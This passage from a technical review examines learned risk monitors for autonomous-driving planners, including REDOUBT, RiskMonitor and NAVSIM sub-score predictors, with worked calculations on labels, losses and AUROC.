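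Replacing the hard threshold with a smooth curve would be easy and would keep more of the information in the energy, since the training loss for a yes-or-no classifier also accepts targets between 0 and 1. For instance, passing (E − 0.35)/0.1 through a logistic function would turn the example's energies of 0.43 and 0.30 into targets of 0.69 and 0.38. The network could also predict the energy directly. Wang and colleagues did not test either option, so it is hard to say how much the hard threshold hurts performance.

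### Training three outputs on a frozen planner

Wang and colleagues first train each planner with its original settings. They then freeze its scene encoder and trajectory decoder and train the monitor for 25 epochs, or passes through the data. The monitor works from the planner's internal representation of the scene and has three outputs, called heads:

- the probability of a positive collision label,
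- the probability of a positive off-road label,
- the imitation error.

The imitation error needs no pseudo-label, because the log contains the human's trajectory. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted and actual imitation error, plus each classifier's binary cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label.

Suppose the heads output 0.7 for a collision and 0.2 for an off-road event for the example trajectory. The labels are 1 and 0, so the two classifiers contribute −ln 0.7 = 0.36 and −ln 0.8 = 0.22 to the loss. If the true imitation error is 0.5 m and the prediction is 0.8 m, the third head contributes 0.09, and the total loss is 0.67.

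The formula for collisions is simple, but for moving obstacles it needs their future positions. A log contains these positions, but a vehicle on the road does not have them, so the collision head has to predict from the present scene whether the plan will run into someone.

This argument is weaker for off-road events. The vehicle already has the map when it decides, so it could calculate the off-road energy of the chosen trajectory directly.

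PLUTO does something similar when it selects a trajectory. It simulates how the vehicle would follow each of the 20 highest-scoring candidates, excludes those that would cause an at-fault collision with road users on their forecast paths, and ranks the rest by combining hand-written rules with the network's score. On 1,090 test scenarios, this step raised the collision score from 96.2 to 98.3 and the drivable-area score from 98.5 to 99.7. The comfort score fell from 96.4 to 91.9, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to more frequent emergency stops.

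A direct check of this kind would be a natural baseline for REDOUBT. But Wang and colleagues compared their violation heads only with the energy score, so we do not know how much the heads would add to a direct check. The heads could be most useful when the check relies on a wrong forecast. They might also help when no candidate is safe. PLUTO's selection step cannot solve that case, although the direct check could also raise an alarm.

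### Putting moving road users on the map

A signed distance map is static, so it suits road edges and parked cars. Including moving road users requires choosing which of their positions to draw. Wang and colleagues describe the energy as depending on future distances to obstacles or surrounding road users, but they mention only a single mask when describing the map and do not explain how it includes moving vehicles.

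The choice could change many labels. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s, 20 m behind a car moving at the same speed. A second car is approaching from a side road and will cross the ego vehicle's path in three seconds, just as the ego vehicle arrives.

| Positions on the map | Car ahead | Crossing car |
|---|---|---|
| Current positions | Labelled a collision after about two seconds, although the gap never closes | Missed, because the car is not yet on the path |
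| Recorded future positions | Labelled safe | Labelled a collision |
| The planner's own forecasts | Labelled safe if the forecast is right | Missed if the planner expects the car to stop |

Recorded positions give the most sensible labels here, but they require a separate map for each time step. With PLUTO's grid and 80 time steps, that means 20 million cells per scene, which is a lot but feasible because the labels are needed only during training. Forecasts would be a poor source of labels for a monitor because the labels would repeat the planner's mistakes.

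Anyone reusing the labels should check Wang and colleagues' code for how the map treats moving vehicles and which threshold and radius it uses.

### Adding the planner's own confidence

REDOUBT combines the output of each violation head with the energy score from the planner's candidates:

final score = λ × predicted violation risk + (1 − λ) × energy score.

Wang and colleagues normalise both terms, then weight them with a λ between 0 and 1, where 1 uses only the violation head and 0 only the energy score. They found that values between 0.5 and 0.8 worked best.

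The printed formula has a problem with its sign. The predicted risk rises with danger, but the energy score rises with the planner's confidence, as Wang and colleagues themselves state. Adding them makes a confident planner look more dangerous. Take two decisions, with both terms normalised to lie between 0 and 1 and λ = 0.6:

| Decision | Predicted risk | Energy score | Sum as printed | Sum with 1 − energy |
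|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, planner unsure | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| B, planner confident | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

The violation head and the planner's lack of confidence both indicate that A is riskier, yet the printed sum ranks B higher.

This may only be a notation error. The same paper uses the same form of sum to measure scene familiarity, where the signs are consistent because both terms rise with familiarity. Many definitions of energy also put a minus sign in front of the logarithm. If the code does that, or reverses the score during normalisation, the sum makes sense.

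Adding the energy score raised the AUROC for all four planners in every closed-loop test, which suggests that the two terms move in the same direction in practice. But the AUROC would also have risen if the researchers had chosen the best λ for each planner on the test data, because λ = 1 is always an option and reproduces the violation head's own result. The paper does not mention separate data for tuning λ. Anyone implementing the method would be safest checking the direction of both terms on held-out drives before adding them.

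The final score is no longer a probability, even though the heads output probabilities. The heads estimate the probability of a positive pseudo-label, which may differ from the probability of a crash.

### How well the scores predict simulated violations

Wang and colleagues trained their monitor on 300,000 nuPlan scenarios of the more common types and evaluated it on 19,685 scenarios that also included rare types. They tested it on four planners: PlanTF, PLUTO, GameFormer and PlanScope. The violations in the test came from closed-loop simulation rather than from the geometric rule that produced the training labels.

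The table shows the AUROC of the violation heads alone, followed by the AUROC after adding the energy score.

| Violation and traffic | PlanTF | PLUTO | GameFormer | PlanScope | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, non-reactive | 69.0 → 70.5% | 68.1 → 71.6% | 63.0 → 74.4% | 72.6 → 74.4% | 68.2 → 72.7% |
| Collision, reactive | 69.6 → 72.0% | 76.8 → 78.1% | 71.1 → 73.4% | 71.1 → 79.5% | 72.1 → 75.7% |
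| Off-road, non-reactive | 82.3 → 82.3% | 75.5 → 77.3% | 75.3 → 75.4% | 74.9 → 75.0% | 77.0 → 77.5% |
| Off-road, reactive | 83.6 → 84.0% | 76.7 → 76.9% | 75.6 → 76.9% | 78.5 → 80.0% | 78.6 → 79.5% |

The heads alone beat the energy score alone, which averaged between 60% and 67%, so the pseudo-labels carry information about violations in simulation. Even the better of the two collision averages, 75.7%, is far too low for a reliable alarm, but it is high enough to be useful for choosing which scenes engineers should review first.

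Off-road events were easier to predict than collisions on average. Road edges do not move, so an off-road label depends only on the plan and the map, while a collision also depends on what other people do. The off-road head worked best on PlanTF, which learns purely by imitation. PLUTO and PlanScope already train against a similar distance penalty, so they may produce fewer overlaps for the monitor to learn from, though four planners are too few to confirm this.

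The energy score mainly helps predict collisions. It raised the average collision AUROC by 4.6 percentage points in non-reactive traffic and 3.6 in reactive traffic, but raised the off-road AUROC by less than one point in both.

The average gains also depend heavily on single planners. In non-reactive traffic, the AUROC for predicting GameFormer's collisions rose by 11.5 points, from 63.0% to 74.4%, compared with an average of 2.2 points for the other three planners. This is surprising, because the energy score alone had an AUROC of only 52.9% for these collisions, barely better than chance.

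A rough calculation shows how unusual the gain is. Suppose the two scores are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread for failures and safe cases. Each AUROC then corresponds to a value z on the standard normal curve, and the best weighted sum has

z = √(z₁² + z₂²).

For GameFormer, z₁ is 0.331 and z₂ is 0.074. Their combined value is 0.339, which corresponds to an AUROC of 63.3%, far below the reported 74.4%. For PLUTO, the same calculation gives 73.7%, slightly above the reported 71.6%, as expected if the two scores partly overlap.

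GameFormer's result is still possible if the errors of the two scores are strongly related and cancel in the sum. It could also come from the normalisation or from how the researchers chose λ. Until someone reproduces it, the other planners' smaller gains are probably a better guide to how much the energy score improves collision prediction in non-reactive traffic.

The paper also does not explain how it combines the monitor's scores for individual decisions into one score per drive. nuPlan simulates 15 seconds at ten steps per second, so the planner makes about 150 decisions before the benchmark records whether the drive contained a violation. Taking the highest score would test whether the monitor reacts at some point during the drive, while taking the first would test whether it can predict a violation up to 15 seconds ahead. The results therefore do not show how early a warning would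 come.

The monitor is fast enough to run in a vehicle. REDOUBT, including its detector for unfamiliar scenes, adds 3.1 to 3.3 milliseconds per decision for three of the planners and 10.8 for GameFormer. Wang and colleagues assume a planner that runs 20 times a second, which leaves 50 milliseconds per decision, of which the monitor takes 6% to 22%. It is this fast partly because it needs the distance map only to create training labels.

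### Where geometry and violations part ways

Geometric overlap does not determine who is at fault. If the ego vehicle is waiting at a red light and the car behind fails to stop, the circles overlap the other car just as they would if the ego vehicle had driven into it, but nuPlan does not count a collision in which the ego vehicle is standing still. A more detailed rule could exclude such cases by using the ego vehicle's speed and the side of the impact, neither of which is included in the violation energy.

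The label is also computed as if the vehicle would follow each plan to the end, but in closed loop the planner replans every tenth of a second. An overlap seven seconds ahead may disappear before the vehicle gets there, so some positive labels describe crashes that would never happen. The label can also miss danger, because a vehicle may drift towards the road edge through many small tracking errors even though each of its plans stays on the road.

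When a planner relies on cameras or lidar, its map is also uncertain. The blog post on PLUTO's penalty points out that perception systems usually estimate the probability that a cell is occupied, while a signed distance map needs each cell marked as occupied or free. A high cut-off can ignore real obstacles, and a low one blocks free areas. The post proposes a smoothed distance that uses the probabilities directly. With its suggested smoothing value of 0.47 m, a single cell 1 m away with an occupancy probability of 0.5 is treated as 1.14 m away. On a noisy map of kerbs, however, applying a cut-off gave more accurate distances.

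Other drivers' reactions are the hardest thing to capture. Suppose a planner chooses to merge into a gap that the human driver in the log did not take. In the log, the car behind the gap kept its speed, so the planned path overlaps its recorded position and gets a collision label. A real driver would probably have braked. Now suppose the human in the log went first at a junction while another car waited. If the planner delays instead, the recorded car still waits and the plan is labelled safe, but a real driver might have pulled out in front of the ego vehicle.

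## Can a monitor learn risk from the planner's own collision loss?

Some planners already train on a distance penalty that can supply the labels for a risk monitor. UniAD, for example, trains partly on such a penalty, called a collision loss. A small network might predict this loss from what the planner has computed by the time it decides.

Xiong and colleagues built such a network, RiskMonitor. They first published it in March 2025 under the name CATPlan and have since revised the method, so results for CATPlan do not describe the current monitor.

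### Predicting another network's loss

The general technique, loss prediction, comes from work on choosing which unlabelled images people should annotate next. Annotation is expensive, and training a network on images it already handles well improves it little. In *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, Yoo and Kweon (2019) therefore attached a small module to the main network and trained it to predict the main network's loss on each image. People then annotated the images with the highest predicted losses.

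The module takes features from several hidden layers, compresses each set into a short vector, joins the vectors and outputs one number. Making the module larger hardly changed its performance. In each experimental round, Yoo and Kweon added 1,000 newly annotated images to the training set. Their selection method beat earlier ones on image classification, object detection and human pose estimation. It suited all three tasks because every network trains on some loss, whatever its output.

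Training the module to match the loss directly, with a squared error, failed. The main network was still learning, so its losses kept shrinking, and the module mostly adapted to the changing scale. Yoo and Kweon compared pairs of images instead. If image i has a higher true loss than image j, the module pays the penalty

max(0, ξ − (l̂ᵢ − l̂ⱼ)),

where l̂ is the predicted loss and ξ is a margin, which they set to 1. Suppose the true losses are 2.0 and 0.5 and the predictions are 1.2 and 0.9. The order is right but the gap is only 0.3, so the penalty is 0.7. It would still be 0.7 if further training halved both true losses.

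RiskMonitor avoids the problem because its planner is frozen, so the losses no longer change. It also has the simpler task of predicting whether the collision loss is positive.

### When is a loss predictable?

If a network could be trusted to estimate its own errors, a second network would be unnecessary. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, worked out when the second network can do better. They consider a classifier that gives an event the probability p and pays the squared error. If p is correct, the expected loss is p(1 − p), so this is the classifier's own estimate. If the true probability is p*, the expected loss is

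p(1 − p) + (p* − p)(1 − 2p).

Suppose a classifier gives an event a probability of 0.1 both in car parks and at junctions, but the event happens 10% of the time in car parks and 50% of the time at junctions. The classifier's own estimate of its loss is 0.09 in both places. That is correct in car parks, but the expected loss at junctions is 0.41. A loss predictor that can distinguish junctions from car parks will detect the difference.

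Gollakota and colleagues prove that this holds in general. A loss predictor can beat the classifier's own estimate of its loss only if the classifier's probabilities are wrong on average within some recognisable group of inputs. A classifier with no such group is called *multicalibrated*. A loss predictor that beats this estimate is therefore also evidence that the classifier could be better.

The theorem does not apply directly to planners. A planner that learned by imitation gives no probability of a collision, so it has no estimate of its own collision loss for the monitor to improve on. Gollakota and colleagues note that loss prediction may be useful in such cases. The practical implication is still similar, because RiskMonitor uses only what the planner has already computed. Whenever it correctly predicts a collision, the planner's computations contained information that could have led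 to a better plan.

### What RiskMonitor takes in and what it predicts

The label is positive if the plan brings the ego vehicle within one metre of another road user's annotated position. Xiong and colleagues use UniAD's collision loss for all four of the planners they test, so for three of them the loss is not the planner's own.

*PPAD* (2023), which describes a related planner, reports that VAD's collision loss compares the plan with the most confident forecast for each road user. Labels based on that loss would repeat VAD's forecasting mistakes.

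The monitor's inputs are vectors from inside the planner, such as those in UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (2023). UniAD keeps one vector for the ego vehicle and one for each road user it tracks. It adds the navigation command (left, right or straight on) to the ego vector, then updates the result with features from a bird's-eye view of the scene to produce a plan vector. A decoder turns the plan vector into six positions over the next three seconds.

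RiskMonitor uses cross-attention to combine the plan vector with the road users' vectors. It applies learned transformations to the vectors, then scores each road user by comparing its transformed vector with the plan's. A softmax turns the scores into weights for averaging the road users' vectors, and a final classifier turns that average into a risk score. In principle, the monitor can give more weight to the road users that matter for this plan and very little to a car parked far behind.

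A weighted average can understate the risk from a single dangerous road user. Suppose one of twenty road users should have a risk of 0.9 and the others 0.02. With equal weights, the average is 0.06. If the dangerous one has a score 3 higher than the rest, its weight rises to 0.51 and the average to 0.47, which is still well below 0.9.

RiskMonitor-G, the stronger version, adds the relative geometry between the plan and each road user, and uses the highest risk score among the road users instead of the average. In the example, its output would be 0.9 however many harmless cars surround the dangerous one. The disadvantage is that a wrongly high score for one road user is enough to cause a false alarm. If every safe scene had twenty harmless road users, each with an independent 1% chance of such a score, 18% of safe scenes would trigger an alarm.

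### Training with few positive examples

Only 7.4% to 8.1% of the plans have a positive label, depending on the planner. A network can reach about 92% accuracy by classifying every plan as safe, so Xiong and colleagues use two standard remedies for this imbalance.

Focal loss reduces the influence of examples that the network already gets right. It multiplies the usual cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the network improves:

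−(1 − p)^γ ln p,

where p is the probability given to the correct label and γ is often 2. Take 100 plans, of which eight are positive, and a network that outputs a risk of 0.2 for all of them. For the safe plans p is 0.8, and for the positive ones it is 0.2.

| | Loss from 92 safe plans | Loss from 8 positive plans | Share from positive plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 20.5 | 12.9 | 39% |
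| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.8 | 8.2 | 91% |

With focal loss, the positive plans dominate the training signal even though there are so few of them.

Bagging trains several copies of the monitor on different samples of the data and averages their outputs. Averaging makes the result depend less on which of the few positive examples each copy saw. The samples can also contain a larger share of positives than the full data. If each copy trains on all 800 positives and a different 1,600 of the 9,200 negatives, a third of its examples are positive, and five copies together still cover most of the negatives. This rebalancing helps with ranking, but it means a score of 0.6 need not correspond to a 60% chance of a collision.

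Neither remedy creates new kinds of failure. A planner learns to reduce its collision loss on the recordings it trains on, so the positives that remain in them may be fewer than on unfamiliar roads, and different in kind. A monitor trained on the same recordings learns mainly from these remaining positives.

### Results on recorded drives

Xiong and colleagues tested the monitor in open loop on the nuScenes drives and scored each frame separately.

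Across the four planners, RiskMonitor-G reached an AUROC of 90.3% to 90.8% and an AP of 51% to 62%. The AUROCs of the dropout and ensemble scores in the same study are more than 20 percentage points lower, even at the top of their 95% intervals, so chance cannot explain the difference.

The half-point spread in AUROC between the four planners, however, is too small to be meaningful. Advani, Hogale and Kumar, who later tested similar monitors on nuScenes, had 5,119 usable frames in the validation set. With that many frames and 8% positives, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about two points on either side of an AUROC of 90%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the approximation assumes independent frames and frames from the same drive resemble each other.

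An AP of 51% to 62% is at least six times the base rate. A monitor with this AP would be very useful for choosing recordings to inspect, but many of its alarms would be false at a threshold low enough to catch most positives.

### A hand-written rule does almost as well at the top of the ranking

A much simpler monitor raises an alarm only when the plan overlaps the planner's forecast for another road user. This rule needs no training. Xiong and colleagues found no significant difference in AP between the rule and the learned monitor.

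The reason is that the rule is precise but misses about half of the collisions. To see how this affects the two measures, suppose 80 of 1,000 plans are positive and the rule flags 45 plans, 40 of them correctly.

- **AP:** the rule finds half of the positives at a precision of 40/45, or 89%. The other half share a score of zero with all the unflagged safe plans, so the only way to catch them is to flag everything, at a precision of 8%. The AP is 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.48.
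- **AUROC:** for a yes-or-no score, this is (1 + recall − false-positive rate)/2. The false-positive rate is 5/920, so the AUROC is 0.75.

A rule of this kind can thus match a learned monitor on AP while its AUROC is 15 points lower. For someone who wants a few reliable alarms, the rule works almost as well. But it has no threshold to lower, so an engineer who wants to catch 80% of the collisions cannot use it.

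UniAD's design helps explain why the alarms are precise and why they miss half of the collisions. After the network produces a plan, UniAD adjusts it to avoid places where it predicts other road users will be. Hu and colleagues do this by minimising a cost function that penalises departing from the original plan and coming close to cells predicted to be occupied. This removes many of the conflicts that UniAD's own predictions reveal. If a plan still overlaps a forecast, avoiding the other road user was probably difficult, so an alarm is usually right. The remaining collisions come largely from wrong predictions, so a rule that relies on those predictions misses them.

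Xiong and colleagues also tested two ways to make the rule less abrupt. One treats each forecast as a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions. UniAD's forecasts already have this form, with six possible paths for each road user. Suppose a neighbouring car has an 80% chance of staying in its lane, where the expected gap to the ego vehicle is 1.5 m, and a 20% chance of cutting in, where the expected gap is zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the chance that the gap falls below one metre is

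0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.32.

An overlap rule that uses only the most likely forecast would give this plan a score of zero. The mixture gives it a middling score, higher than a plan on an empty road would get. But the score is only as accurate as the forecast's probabilities. If the forecaster gave the cut-in a 1% chance, the score would fall to 0.17.

The other variant applies the rule to each member of an ensemble and counts the alarms. This is the count that did much better than endpoint variance. With five members, the score can take six values, so it breaks up the large group of plans that a single rule scores as zero. But it requires five sets of planning modules, whereas RiskMonitor adds one small network to a single planner.

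### Do the internal vectors help?

Xiong and colleagues removed parts of the monitor in turn and found that most of the gain comes from the relative geometry. Without the geometry, RiskMonitor has only the internal vectors and does clearly worse than RiskMonitor-G.

The vectors should already contain most of the geometry, since the planner decodes its plan from the plan vector and its forecasts from the road users' vectors. But a small network given only the vectors would have to learn to decode the positions and compare them, using few positive examples. Supplying the geometry means the network doesn't have to learn these steps.

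An independent study, *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026), casts more doubt on the vectors. It compares small classifiers trained on VAD with different inputs. One used the planner's internal vector for the plan, another used only 24 numbers describing the vehicle's own state, the navigation command and the planned path, and a combined version used both. The table gives their AUROCs for three definitions of failure.

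| Input | More than 2 m from the human's path on average | Within 1 m of a road user | New contact with the road boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal vector | 86.8% | 70.5% | 78.0% |
| State, command and path | 92.4% | 70.3% | 81.8% |
| Both | 91.7% | – | 80.2% |

Adding the internal vector to the 24 numbers never gave a statistically clear improvement. Much of what the vector contains about failure seems to be available from the car's speed and planned path. Advani and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that draws lane maps, where a monitor using only the predicted lanes reached 82.5% and one using internal features reached 78.0%.

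Some of the high figures also come from recognising the type of manoeuvre. When failure meant a final heading more than 10 degrees from the human's, the navigation command alone gave an AUROC of 79.5%, because such differences are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Among strongly curved paths, every monitor was close to chance. A collision monitor could similarly raise its AUROC by giving high scores to all dense traffic, but this would do little to separate dangerous plans from safe ones in that traffic.

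The middle column is the closest to RiskMonitor's task. Advani and colleagues also tried an attention model on the vectors of 32 road users, much like RiskMonitor without geometry, and it reached an AUROC of only 69.7%. RiskMonitor-G's is more than 20 points higher for the same planner. That difference agrees with the ablation, but not all of it comes from geometry, because the studies trained their monitors differently and used different labels. Advani and colleagues labelled 12.8% of VAD's plans positive, while Xiong and colleagues labelled 7.7% positive.

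Internal vectors may still help predict collisions. The 24 numbers contain no information about where other road users are, so they are a weak baseline for this kind of failure. Advani and colleagues recommend adding the vectors to a strong baseline and measuring the improvement. For collisions, that baseline should include the distances between the plan and the forecasts. The vectors could then help by indicating which forecasts are unreliable, which the distances do not show.

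Closed-loop driving offers separate evidence that UniAD does not make full use of the geometry it predicts. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) keeps UniAD's perception but replaces its planning module with a textbook planner that searches for a path and then optimises it. In the HUGSIM driving simulator, this raised the average score from 26.6 to 45.4 in scenarios with an added stationary car and from 12.5 to 30.3 in those with an oncoming car. The textbook planner starts more slowly, which might have made it safer, but the gain was largest where the two planners drove at similar speeds.

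In the same experiment, geometry stopped helping when the forecasts were wrong. In the textbook planner's worst losses, another car turned towards the ego vehicle and UniAD had not forecast the turn. UniAD's planner drove faster and had already passed when the car arrived, while the slower textbook planner was hit. A monitor that measures distances to those forecasts would have the same weakness unless it had learned when they are unreliable.

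### Collisions with objects the planner missed

If the planner has not detected an object, there is no forecast to measure a distance to, and usually no vector for the monitor to use. Hu and colleagues explain that UniAD passes on a new object only if its detection score reaches 0.4, and drops a tracked object if its score stays below 0.35 for two seconds. A pedestrian below these thresholds never reaches the part of the planner that supplies the monitor with road users' vectors.

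Undetected objects account for 10.6% of the collisions in UniAD's plans and 20.7% of those in VAD's. If the overlap rule misses half of the collisions for both planners, these objects make up about a fifth of the misses for UniAD and two fifths for VAD. The rest involve road users that the planner detected but whose position or movement it got wrong. A learned monitor has the most room to improve on the rule in these cases.

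RiskMonitor has some chance of predicting collisions with undetected objects, because its training labels come from annotations that include those objects. For VAD, a monitor that ranked these collisions at random and all others perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.793 + 0.207 × 0.5, or 0.897. RiskMonitor-G reached at least 0.903, and it certainly does not rank the others perfectly. If its AUROC on the others is 0.95, its AUROC on collisions with undetected objects must be about 0.72.

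Undetected road users may often be in crowds, where the monitor gives high scores because of the people and cars around them. In UniAD, the plan vector also draws directly on the bird's-eye features, which may contain traces of an object too faint for the detector. But the monitor could still give a score near zero if an undetected cyclist is alone at night and leaves no usable trace in those features.

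### Labels without crashes

RiskMonitor needs no labelled failures in the sense that it can be trained without real or simulated crashes. However, training requires the annotated position of every nearby road user for several seconds after each plan. Developers who trained their planner on annotated data already have these positions, so the labels cost them almost nothing. To extend the monitor to a new city, a company must first annotate recordings from there, and three-dimensional boxes around every car and pedestrian are among the more expensive annotations.

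The collision loss also covers only other road users, so a plan that leaves the road without coming near anyone has a loss of zero. The same approach should work with a loss for road edges. Advani and colleagues obtained figures of around 80% for boundary contact, which suggests that such failures are at least partly predictable.

The more serious limitation is that a plan can be labelled a collision without hitting anything. In Hu and colleagues' original tests, UniAD's plans collided in 0.31% of cases on average, and in 0.71% at the three-second mark. Xiong and colleagues label 8.09% of its plans as collisions. The two studies count differently, but most of the gap probably comes from the one-metre margin. If so, the great majority of these "collisions" are near approaches, and many may be harmless. For example, a car passing 80 cm from a row of parked vans gets a positive label in many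 consecutive frames.

One advantage of the margin is that it helps detect crashes that happen between the plan's positions. The plan contains a position only every half second, and two cars that cross at right angles at 15 m/s may overlap for just 0.4 seconds, so a check for actual contact could miss the crash. Adding a metre of clearance on each side lengthens the detectable overlap in a direct hit to about 0.53 seconds, which always includes at least one checked position.

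Like REDOUBT's pseudo-labels, a positive label describes a plan that nobody executed. RiskMonitor's AUROC of 90% therefore measures how well it predicts whether a plan would pass within a metre of another road user if the vehicle followed it unchanged and no road user reacted.

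## What do labels from simulated driving add?

A simulator can drive a plan through a controller and record what happens, information that the distance-based labels described so far leave out. Some researchers simulate a few seconds of each candidate trajectory and train a network to predict the results, mainly to help the planner choose between candidates. Others let a planner drive whole routes until something goes wrong, then train a monitor to recognise the moments before the failure.

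### How a simulated drive becomes a label

Most work on scoring candidates uses NAVSIM, which runs a single four-second plan against recorded traffic, at ten steps a second according to *FPD-Drive* (2026). A rule-based program then gives the drive five sub-scores between 0 and 1:

| Sub-score | Rule |
|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 0 for hitting another road user, 0.5 for hitting a static object, otherwise 1 |
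| Drivable area (DAC) | 1 if the vehicle stays inside, otherwise 0 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 1 if a collision would stay far enough away with everyone keeping their speed and heading |
| Comfort (C) | 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within limits |
| Ego progress (EP) | distance covered along the lane, relative to a reference |

The details for collisions and progress come from *FlowR2A* (2026), and those for time to collision and comfort from *MORE* (2026). Unlike REDOUBT's violation energy, the time-to-collision rule penalises some near misses.

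### Learning to predict the sub-scores

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the approach that later scorers build on in *Hydra-MDP*. They sampled 700,000 human trajectories, clustered them into up to 8,192 typical trajectories, and simulated each one in every training scene. The simulator used the annotated positions of all road users, but the network received only camera and lidar data and learned to predict the simulator's sub-scores for each trajectory.

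Testing each of the 8,192 trajectories in each of the roughly 103,000 scenes that Rao and colleagues used would take about 850 million short simulations. But the trajectories never change, so the labels stay valid however often developers retrain the network.

One comparison bears on whether a monitor needs to learn or could instead check plans directly against detected objects. A planner with 4,096 fixed trajectories scored 79.7 out of 100. Checking its trajectories against the system's own detections raised the score to 79.9, while learning the sub-scores raised it to 82.6. The direct check probably helped less because it repeats the detector's mistakes, whereas the labels used for learning come from annotated objects. Predicting the sub-scores separately also worked better than predicting the overall score directly.

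Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SparseDriveV2*, describe a current version. They combine 1,024 path shapes with 256 speed profiles, which gives 262,144 possible trajectories. A quick first round of scoring keeps 20 shapes and 20 profiles, and only the resulting 400 trajectories get simulator labels. The training loss is

L = L_path + L_vel + L_traj + α L_metric.

The first three terms reward shapes, speeds and complete trajectories for being close to the human's. Only the last one contains information about failure:

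L_metric = −Σₘ [yₘ ln sₘ + (1 − yₘ) ln(1 − sₘ)],

where sₘ is the network's prediction for sub-score m, yₘ is the simulator's value, and α sets how much the term counts. SparseDriveV2 scored 92.0 on NAVSIM, compared with 86.5 for Hydra-MDP with an image network of the same size.

### One predicted violation can veto a trajectory

To choose a trajectory, SparseDriveV2 combines the predicted sub-scores with the benchmark's own formula:

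score = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP) / 12.

Suppose a planner behind a slow cyclist has three candidates:

| Candidate | NC | DAC | TTC | C | EP | Weighted average | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, overtakes fast and close | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| B, overtakes with more room | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| C, waits | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

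A has the best weighted average, but its final score is only 0.09 because its low collision sub-score multiplies everything else, and high progress or comfort scores can't make up for that.

The planner chooses B, although C is safer. If we treat the two safety sub-scores as independent probabilities, the predicted chance of a violation is 1 − 0.97 × 0.98, or 5%, for B and 2% for C. One minus the final score would make C look riskier than B (0.27 against 0.15) only because C is slow, so a monitor should use the safety sub-scores alone.

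### Do the sub-scores measure the risk of the chosen trajectory?

Even the safety sub-scores are not quite probabilities, because a collision with a static object has a label of 0.5. Predicting the average label minimizes the loss above, so a predicted NC of 0.5 could mean either a certain collision with a parked car or an even chance of hitting a cyclist.

Focal loss causes a larger distortion. Li and colleagues, who simulated the proposals of MeanFuser and DiffusionDrive, train their scorer with γ = 2. For a trajectory that fails 5% of the time, predicting a failure probability of about 25% minimises this loss. That greatly overstates the risk, although the order of the trajectories on that sub-score stays the same.

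Developers also adjust the outputs to get better driving. Li, Wang and colleagues raised each safety sub-score to a power between 0.1 and 1. They chose the powers with a grid search over all the weights in the formula, which improved their overall score from 83.0 to 85.7. This is sensible for choosing a trajectory, but it makes the outputs even less like probabilities.

Choosing the candidate with the lowest estimated risk adds an error in the opposite direction. Suppose ten candidates each have a 10% chance of failing, and the scorer's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The lowest estimate averages 5.4%, so the chosen candidate looks about half as risky as it is. Similar candidates probably have similar errors, which would make the effect smaller in practice.

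Li and colleagues added a scorer to MeanFuser to choose among the planner's eight proposed trajectories, and trained it on those proposals. On 12,146 test scenes, it chose a trajectory that broke a safety rule in 3.70% of cases, or about 450 scenes. The chosen trajectory left the drivable area in 2.05% of scenes, although all eight proposals left it in only about 0.85%.

When every proposal is bad, all the sub-scores may be low, so the same network could give a useful warning. In the remaining 1.2%, the scorer ranked an off-road path above one that stayed on the road. A monitor that reuses the scorer's sub-scores will probably miss many of those cases.

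The best candidate often scores much higher than the chosen one. In the training diagnostics of *WTR-Drive* (Xing, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the best candidate averaged 96.6 and the chosen one 89.1 on 512 validation scenes. These studies measure how well the chosen trajectories drive, but not how well the sub-scores rank those trajectories by risk. An AUROC for the chosen trajectories would measure that ranking without new simulations.

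### Making bad examples on purpose

A good planner proposes few trajectories near the line between safe and unsafe driving, where a scorer most needs examples. Three studies from 2026 deal with this shortage in different ways.

Li and colleagues create examples by shifting the human trajectory sideways towards the nearest road edge, or forwards towards the vehicle ahead. Each direction gives up to four samples, one near miss and three violations of increasing size. If the human stayed 2 m from the edge, for example, the near miss stays 0.6 m inside the edge and the violations cross it by 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 m. In the forward direction, the near miss leaves a gap of 0.5 m, and the violations overlap the vehicle ahead by 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 m. A search finds the smallest shift that reaches each of these distances.

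Their main ablation tests whether the design matters or whether any extra data would do. It compares the designed samples with the same number of random ones, using an extended NAVSIM score that includes rules such as obeying traffic lights:

| Training data for the scorer | DiffusionDrive | MeanFuser |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's proposals | 89.71 | 90.12 |
| Proposals and random samples | 89.72 | 90.22 |
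| Proposals and designed samples | 90.05 | 90.41 |

The standard deviation over three training runs is at most 0.06, so the advantage of the designed samples is small but clear. The sideways samples alone account for the whole improvement in staying on the road. For MeanFuser, the sideways and forward samples together reduced the share of choices that break a safety rule from 3.70% to 3.35%, a difference of about 40 scenes, but the collision score hardly changed.

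Rao and colleagues produce a much wider range of alternatives for their planner, DriveSTA. They move the end of the human trajectory forwards, backwards or sideways, bend the rest smoothly to match, and simulate the result. Of the paths they kept, 49% got the full score and 34% scored zero. They use the good alternatives as extra targets for the part of the planner that proposes trajectories. They train the scorer on the planner's 64 proposals and 64 stored paths from across the range of scores.

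Adding the good alternatives as targets, with the other training terms unchanged, raised the score of the chosen trajectories from 93.78 to 94.42. Adding the stored paths to the scorer's training lowered the score from 94.53 to 94.42. With only one training run per setting, that drop is too small to mean much, but the stored failures did not help.

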